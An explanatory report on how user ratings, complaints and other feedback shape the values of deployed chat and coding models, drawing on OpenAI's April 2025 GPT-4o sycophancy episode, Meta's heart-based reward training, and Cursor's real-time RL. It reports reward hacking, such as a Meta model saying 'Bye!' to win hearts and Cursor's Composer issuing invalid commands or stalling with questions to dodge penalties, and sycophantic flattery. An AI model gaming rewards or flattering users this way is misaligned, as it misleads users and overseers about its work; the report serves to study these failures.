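# How user complaints and feedback shape the values of deployed AI models

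## What counts as user feedback, and when does it set a model's values?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product built on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting how a passage should continue. The company that runs the product keeps changing it. People react to these products constantly. They click a thumbs-up, rephrase a question, write to customer support, cancel in protest, or sue. Some of these reactions reach the people or training processes that can change the model, and any route by which they do is a feedback channel.

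Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. User reactions and these documents sometimes favour different behaviour from the same model. It is an open question which has more influence over a model's values, meaning the priorities it follows when it cannot satisfy everyone.

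### How a company forms and steers a chat model

Training begins with a very large collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent manner and has not been trained to favor helpful answers over rude ones. Its manner and priorities come from post-training, the training that follows.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training. First, the new model learns to imitate examples of ideal answers written by humans or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these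 signals shape the model's behaviour.

People cannot read every answer that a chat model generates during training, so companies train a reward model to rate answers in their place. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual method. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to predict how a person would rate a new answer, and companies then use its scores to train the chat model.

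A company can also use the system prompt to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation. This prompt supplies current facts, such as which products Anthropic sells, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions don't apply to software that developers build with Claude through Anthropic's API.

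A formal specification is a company's written statement of how its models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for humans, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a description of the behaviour the company wants, separate from the methods that produce it. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, primarily for the model, and treats it as the final authority on Claude's behaviour. Claude also uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. A specification can therefore be used directly in post-training, where users' ratings can also be used.

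Neither company claims that its models fully match the text. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, and it treats such cases as serious bugs. Outsiders can use a public specification to tell whether a model's behaviour is intended.

### Five kinds of feedback channel

Feedback channels differ in who can use them and how quickly they lead to changes in a model. That speed depends on how long it takes before a person or a training run uses the feedback, and on how long the fix then takes. The timing of the fixes is unusually well documented for OpenAI's troubled GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which OpenAI says took around 24 hours. Retraining a model takes longer than changing its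 system prompt or restoring an earlier version.

An explicit rating is a user's deliberate judgement of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected user feedback, most commonly with thumbs. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT users cannot revise a rating once they have sent it. Among the 526 users they surveyed in May 2023, a young group with many early adopters, 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written a comment. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in their organisation. Ratings used for training have no effect until the next round of post-training, but they can count sooner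 as statistics. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

Implicit signals are behaviour that a company reads as a judgement, such as continuing, rephrasing, regenerating an answer or leaving. Every user sends them, including people who never rate anything. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such signals in the wording of users' follow-up messages. They sorted the negative ones into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward contained some kind of feedback.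 Praise was rare. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tend to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. A company that simply rewarded praise would therefore sometimes reward this behaviour.

Implicit signals can lead to quick changes when a company can respond by adjusting a setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at the Standard and Light levels after observing that users prefer faster responses.

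Written reports include support tickets, emails, bug reports and the comments that people attach to a rating. They can come from customers and developers as well as ordinary users, and they let people explain a problem in more detail than a click does. Some people look for this route when the problem is serious. When Frik and colleagues gave 13 eBay users imaginary problems to report, some of those with a harmful answer or a technical fault skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting option or customer support. Reports may also become training data. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on, and Anthropic says much the same about bug reports from business customers. Whether a report leads to a change in days or months depends on who reads it and what they decide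 to change. People who write reports seldom learn the outcome. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments in ChatGPT, 11.2% had heard back from OpenAI.

Public protest includes petitions, coordinated cancellations and social media campaigns. Anyone can join, user or not, and people can act together, which the buttons inside ChatGPT do not allow. About a fifth of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had shared feedback outside the product, mostly on X and much less often on Facebook and Reddit. Protest works by persuading executives and staff. It does not have to go through the training process, so it can take effect as soon as they change a prompt or restore an old version.

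Outside pressure comes from the press, politicians and courts. It is the main way for people who are affected by a model but don't use it, such as the parent of a teenage user, to give feedback, though most of them need a journalist, lawyer or legislator to take up their case. A company may have to respond to a news story the same day, while a lawsuit or statute usually takes months or years. OpenAI acknowledges this pressure in the Model Spec, where one of the three goals listed at the start is to maintain its "license to operate".

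### Where a company can respond

A company can respond to the same complaint in different ways. If users say a chatbot is too cold, the company could retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a menu. There are seven main points at which a company can respond.

- Training data. In August 2024 OpenAI described its routine work on GPT-4o as adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods, partly on the basis of user feedback.
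- Reward weights. The company can add a reward signal or change how much one counts. The April 2025 update added a signal from thumbs ratings.
- The system prompt. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational under the heading of a "Personality System Prompt Update".
- The safety filter, meaning software outside the model that checks requests or answers and can block them. A stricter filter changes what users get even though the model stays the same.
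- Routing between models. In 2025 OpenAI began sending the parts of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one handling the rest.
- User settings. ChatGPT users can choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, so the company need not settle on one manner for everybody.
- The choice of which version to release or retire. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025 "by popular demand", and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

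Only changes to training data and reward weights alter the model itself, while the rest alter its instructions, its surroundings or which model a person uses. Changes to the model tend to last longer, because a company can delete a line in a system prompt far more easily than it can undo a disposition from training. Either kind of change may have the same effect on the person in the conversation.

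### When a change sets a value

A company's response to user feedback is value-setting when it changes how a model resolves a conflict between goods, such as candour and comfort or caution and helpfulness. Plenty of feedback has nothing to do with values. For example, if users complain that a model writes dates in a broken format, the company repairs the format and nobody loses anything worth having. But if users dislike being contradicted and the company makes the model less willing to contradict them, conversations become more pleasant, and someone with a false belief about a medicine is less likely to hear that it is false.

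A company can set a model's values through the weight it gives user feedback in training, even if it never writes those values down. Suppose a simplified training process rewards each answer by accuracy + *w* × liking, where liking measures how much users like the answer. With invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for liking, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. At *w* = 0.5 the candid answer gets the higher reward, 1.1 to 1.0. At *w* = 1 the flattering answer does, 1.4 to 1.3. The two are equal at *w* = 0.75, so an engineer who raises the weight above that point trains the model to put comfort ahead of candour, perhaps while thinking only about user satisfaction.

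Many complaints fall somewhere between repair and value-setting, such as the complaint that answers are "too long". This sounds like a matter of style, and OpenAI would class it that way. In its Model Spec, style is a default that the model may adjust from hints in the conversation, whereas only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness or objectivity. Some shortening is harmless. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses, and if the text it cut was repetition, the update was a repair.

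But long answers are often long because they contain warnings and qualifications. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant two months earlier, which OpenAI said directly reflected user feedback, cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Deciding which caveats are unnecessary means weighing caution against ease of reading, and readers who need a caveat would weigh them differently from readers who don't. Length can also be hard to change without changing something else. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve response length, then withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say how the increase was related to the change in length.

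Written guidance now settles fewer of these cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values, and Constantin reported that the new version drops most of the old style rules. The length of a response therefore depends more on training and on how the model interprets what a person wants.

### Three senses of "hidden"

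Critics sometimes say that feedback shapes models in hidden ways. The word covers three situations, and each calls for different evidence.

A company may not disclose a change. Anthropic, for example, has several variants of the core system prompt for its current models but publishes only one of them, which applies to some of the chats that run without web search. In its release note for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentioned subtle changes that made the model "more proactive", but not the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week later, the company described that signal and conceded that its release notes had given too little information.

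A developer may disclose a change without anyone recognising it as a choice of values. OpenAI states that when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if that user has opted out of training in general. Few people would think that this click could affect how candid a future model is with strangers. Some participants in a study by Frik and colleagues thought the buttons only recorded a vote and did not realise that they opened a form for details. The note about caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant is also public, but it describes the change as one of tone, relevance and flow.

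Or the company itself may not have intended the change. The best-documented case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, which OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried the model liked it.

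An earlier update shows how this can happen during routine work. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, according to experiments and user comments. OpenAI told users that it would have liked to explain exactly how the new answers differed, but that how to measure and describe such differences was still a research problem.

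## How does a rating become a change in the model?

Meta has published two detailed accounts of how it turns users' clicks into changes in a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the hearts that people give to answers from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, directly into reinforcement learning. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They decided against putting user signals directly into reinforcement learning, partly because one of their versions failed.

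### From a heart to a label

Suppose someone asks Meta AI for help with a birthday message, likes the answer, presses and holds it, and picks the heart. Meta logs the heart with the conversation. To make a training example, Han and colleagues took up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message and the model's answer, and attached the label 1. An answer without a heart got the label 0. A 0 doesn't mean that the user disliked the answer, because they may have liked it and closed the app without reacting.

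Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a program that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time but useless. Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples in which 100,000, or 10%, had a heart. Raising the share makes the trained program overestimate how often hearts occur, but it should have little effect on how the program ranks answers, and the later training depends on that ranking.

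Meta also considered other signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It wanted one that was common enough, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction, which it measured by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. When the rate of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a person who enjoys chatbots may both give hearts and come back. Because Meta tested the signals against continued use and not against the accuracy of the answers, its choice favoured some values over others before training began.

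Hearts were most common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and what the paper calls "AI bonding". People often gave one when saying goodbye, a habit that later showed up in the model.

### Training a program to predict hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart. They started from a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability. During training, a formula known as binary cross-entropy loss compares each estimate with what the user did:

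loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *s* is the label, 1 for a heart and 0 for none, and *p* is the estimated probability of a heart. If the user gave a heart, the second term is zero, so an estimate of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 a loss of 2.30. If the user gave no heart, the two losses swap. Training adjusts the program to reduce the average loss, so confident mistakes count most. Nie and colleagues used the same formula for several signals, including whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes.

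Reward models usually learn from paired comparisons, but a heart applies to a single answer, and the user may have been reacting to something earlier in the conversation. To test how much the lack of a comparison matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest as if each answer had been rated on its own. That model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

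P[Love] predicted hearts fairly well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier chat models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate measured in their A/B tests. Meta hadn't trained any of those ten models to get hearts, so the correlation can't show how reliable P[Love] remains once a model is trained to score highly on it.

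The reward model also had faults that bear directly on values. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people tend not to react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

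### Mixing hearts with other rewards

Han and colleagues used three reward models to train a larger version of Llama 3. Two of them, for helpfulness and safety, had learned from expert annotators, whom Meta trains to judge answers by written guidelines. The third, P[Love], had learned from users. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four answers, a reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. A penalty kept the chat model from differing too much from its original version.

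The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on love: 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

Meta's weights give a new version of the earlier trade-off between candour and liking. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single sum decides which answer wins:

score = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × love

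Consider a candid answer and a warm one, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Love | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
| Warm | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.938 |

Without the love score, the candid answer scores 0.042 higher than the warm one. The warm answer's love score is 0.30 higher, so it scores higher overall once *w* exceeds 0.042 ÷ 0.30 = 0.14. Meta's moderate weight is below 0.14 and its aggressive weight is above it, so with these scores, switching between them would change which answer the model learns to give.

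Meta's real procedure gave each reward model its own set of prompts instead of adding up three scores for each answer. The safety prompts were adversarial requests, the love prompts were ordinary user messages, and the weights set how much each task counted. The trade-off still arises because all three tasks change the same model. Han and colleagues found that love and helpfulness generally rose together, while love and safety moved in opposite directions.

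### What the hearts changed

Meta then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of that test with measurements on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
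| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the heart rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Everyone who used the aggressive version got its new manner, including the great majority who never gave a heart. The result for the moderate version is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

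The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind, while a version trained on hearts offered encouragement and a list of resources. It's not obvious which response is better for the user.

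Helpfulness scores from the reward model trained on annotators' judgments fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Safety violations rose slightly in both. The bias against refusals seems to have had little effect on the finished models, since false refusals fell by about one percentage point in the moderate version and barely changed in the aggressive one. This suggests that the safety reward largely worked as Meta intended.

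The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times, and the model repeatedly wished them well and said "Bye!" Han and colleagues concluded that the moderate version struck the better balance. For future work, they suggested counting love only for answers that already score highly on helpfulness.

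Han and colleagues remark that it is "doubly difficult" to understand what such training does, because users, not researchers, define the reward. Anyone at the company can read the annotators' guidelines to find out what the helpfulness reward is supposed to favour, but no such document exists for hearts. The researchers had to work out afterwards what users had been rewarding, by reading answers and running a program that measures sentiment, and they caution that this misses subtler changes. The company still chose the signal and its weight, so it controlled how strongly hearts influenced the model, but not in which direction.

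### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues wanted people to keep talking to AI characters, which is a different goal from that of the makers of a general assistant. Between March 2024 and March 2025, they produced 15 versions of a model for this purpose. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight after it.

Meta's main reward came from annotators, who compared pairs of answers and picked the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing a comment. Nie and colleagues considered these signals noisy even after heavy filtering and gave them a secondary role.

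Each version after the launch went through a seven-day A/B test with two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all. Six of the eight versions increased both measures, one increased only breadth, and one increased only depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

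Version 12 was the failure. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. But breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned to produce answers that the reward model scored too highly. They decided that later versions should win no more than 65% of these comparisons. The evidence for that exact limit is thin, since version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version.

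The team also looked at what its models of user signals had learned, and found four biases:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and give it later, to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This rewards flattery, and the paper compares it to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT.
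- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer.
- A rating may reflect how happy the user already was. The reward model learned to rely on the mood of earlier messages and paid too little attention to the latest answer.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues did not use the signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used only two, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate training data. Existing models write several answers to a prompt, the scoring models rank them, and the best answer enters the training set if its score is high enough. The next version then learns to imitate it. User reactions still influence the model, but they can only favour answers that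 existing models already write, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can keep moving towards whatever the scoring model overrates.

The character models also changed in ways that involve values. Another language model judged their answers on three measures. The figures below are from the paper's appendix, and most cover only some versions.

| Measure | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
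| False refusals, internal conversations | 19.6% (version 1) | 14.6% (version 15) |
| False refusals, user conversations | 48.8% (version 9) | 20.4% (version 15) |
| Preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |

False refusals on internal conversations jumped to 29.0% in version 5 before coming down again. The paper's main text reports that false refusals on user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, but this does not match the appendix. The appendix also has no figures for harmful answers, so we can't tell from it whether the models became more likely to grant requests they should have refused.

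Public ratings can explain only part of this, because all of the recorded fall in preachy tone and about half of the rise in positive sentiment came before the launch. Annotators are a more likely cause. Meta consistently asked them whether an answer was a false refusal, so reducing false refusals was the company's own goal. The character models are therefore stronger evidence that Meta could make a model less cautious and more upbeat, and weaker evidence that users' clicks did so.

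### Choosing among finished versions

Ratings can affect a model without being used to train it. A company can train several versions by other means, try them on users, and release the one that gets the best reactions. OpenAI does this in A/B tests, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues recommend a less resource-intensive variant that uses P[Love] to screen new versions before users see them, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that P[Love] used alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

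GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, has a feature that proposes the next change to the code as a developer types. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) explains that a large language model grades these suggestions during reinforcement learning, using criteria that staff regularly update. Developers' reactions matter later, when GitHub tests new versions of the model. It trains dozens of candidates a month, tests them internally, and gives the most promising ones to a small share of users to measure how often they accept or hide suggestions. In the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and rejected them all. The version it released in November was the first to beat the one from May.

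Selection shapes a model less precisely than training does. Choosing one version out of thirty conveys at most about five bits of information (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9), while Meta's heart predictor learned from a million labelled answers. Users also can't select for a trait that none of the candidates has. But if the candidates differ in how readily they agree with people, and users prefer the agreeable ones, the company will tend to release agreeable models even though it never rewarded agreement during training. Repeated rounds of selection can add up to a large change.

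Copilot's candidates differed in how readily they made suggestions. Some developers had complained of too many interruptions, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously, and GitHub concluded that there was no universal preference. The version it released in May 2025 showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If that rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accepted, the number they accepted barely changed (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). The November version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and, on the same assumption, developers accepted about 4% fewer in total. Showing fewer suggestions is better for developers who dislike interruptions but may be worse for those who wanted more help.

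A code completion tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports A/B tests of a filter that hides suggestions a developer seems unlikely to want. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from the tool's suggestions fell.

Microsoft still separates training from selection in its newest Copilot model, which replaces three older ones. It trained the model with a reward from an AI grader, and users' behaviour in A/B tests helped decide which version to keep, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by its coding and editor teams. A written principle that the best response is sometimes no suggestion also shaped the model, because the team applied it when selecting training data and designing tests.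 The final version, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by about 10%, though this was not statistically significant once the team corrected for testing many measures at once. In a separate test, dismissals fell by 22.4% when the team left the model unchanged and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again.

The feature is used heavily enough for such tests to detect small differences. It handled more than 61 billion successful requests in 90 days, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) announced on 1 December that Microsoft had since made the new model available to paying Copilot users.

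### Coding tools that keep learning from their users

Some companies also retrain the models in their coding tools on what users do. Code suits this approach because a developer who accepts a suggestion usually has to keep working with it, and the company can check later whether the code is still there.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and a coding model called Composer, has the fastest published cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a process that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with it, and turns their responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to update the model, checks the update for signs that it has made the model worse, and releases it. In A/B tests, Composer 1.5's edits were 2.28% more likely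 to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. When Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward.

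At Meta, user signals pushed the other way, towards fewer questions. Choosing when to ask and when to go ahead involves a conflict between caution and helpfulness. At both companies, the details of the measurement changed how the model made that choice, though no one had decided that it should change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will notice it. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet. Both of Composer's tricks worked on rewards that came from real users, and Cursor's staff had to make changes to stop them.

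Tencent's code-suggestion tool learns from developers' corrections instead of ratings. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tracked the place in a file where the tool had suggested code until the developer moved on. They treated the code that was there by then as the answer the tool should have given. Another language model trimmed it to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks removed unreliable examples. Among Tencent Cloud's developers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A correction gives the model much more to learn from than a click does, because the developer has supplied the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one.

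In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on data from individual users unless they opted out. The data includes thumbs ratings and the suggestions that people accept or modify. Customers on its Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and reported that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

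Ordinary conversation offers no finished code to compare with, but the user's next message may contain a correction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes working out how the model would have answered if it had already seen that message, then training it to answer more like that from the start. On real conversations from WildChat, this made models better at following instructions without making them worse at other things. Deciding how far to generalise a correction is harder. If one person asks for a shorter answer, the model could learn to be brief with everyone, only on that topic, or not at all. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply can call for several changes under different conditions, or offer no reliable basis for a lasting one.

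Small errors of this kind can build up when a model learns continually. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with small language models that worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In a shopping task, one program for reading users' reactions classified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training. Another program first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models that used it stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, then slowly declined. Across 97 of the shorter shopping runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts generally ended up worse.

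Kongsilp also ran a customer-service test in which the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The program classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose as training examples were failures that the customer had thanked the model for.

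## What went wrong when OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the version within days because it flattered people, and published two explanations, one in late April and a longer one on 2 May. Much of what outsiders know about the internal decisions comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

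### Warnings before the release

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they felt understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his senior staff to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails weren't complaints, and a company that only counted thumbs would probably have taken the senders for satisfied customers.

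Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the next update to GPT-4o, and his team paid close attention to how many people came back to ChatGPT each day or week. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

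OpenAI also has staff talk to each new model and judge how it feels, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's May account describes a weaker warning. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both versions could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some of its experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and says it did so because of the positive signals from users.

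### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one of the more worrying exchanges, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

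OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began the rollback on Monday 28 April.

The rollback did not get rid of the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, a late March model that staff called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt instead, although it later acknowledged that such changes affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

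The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH, the April update, was in general use for less than a week, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases by itself. GG remained the default after the rollback.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the company's May account, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

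In May, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. The changes included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made matters worse because it can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

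A company can weaken a reward signal without changing it, because each new signal gives the model another way to raise its total reward. This can happen so gradually that no single change looks dangerous. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.10 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.04 towards flattery. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the effects add up. After any one change, the candid answer still gets 0.06 more reward, but after all three, the flattering answer gets 0.02 more. OpenAI routinely tested many small adjustments separately, combined them, and then evaluated the combined model. Only that final evaluation could have caught a problem like this, and only if it measured flattery.

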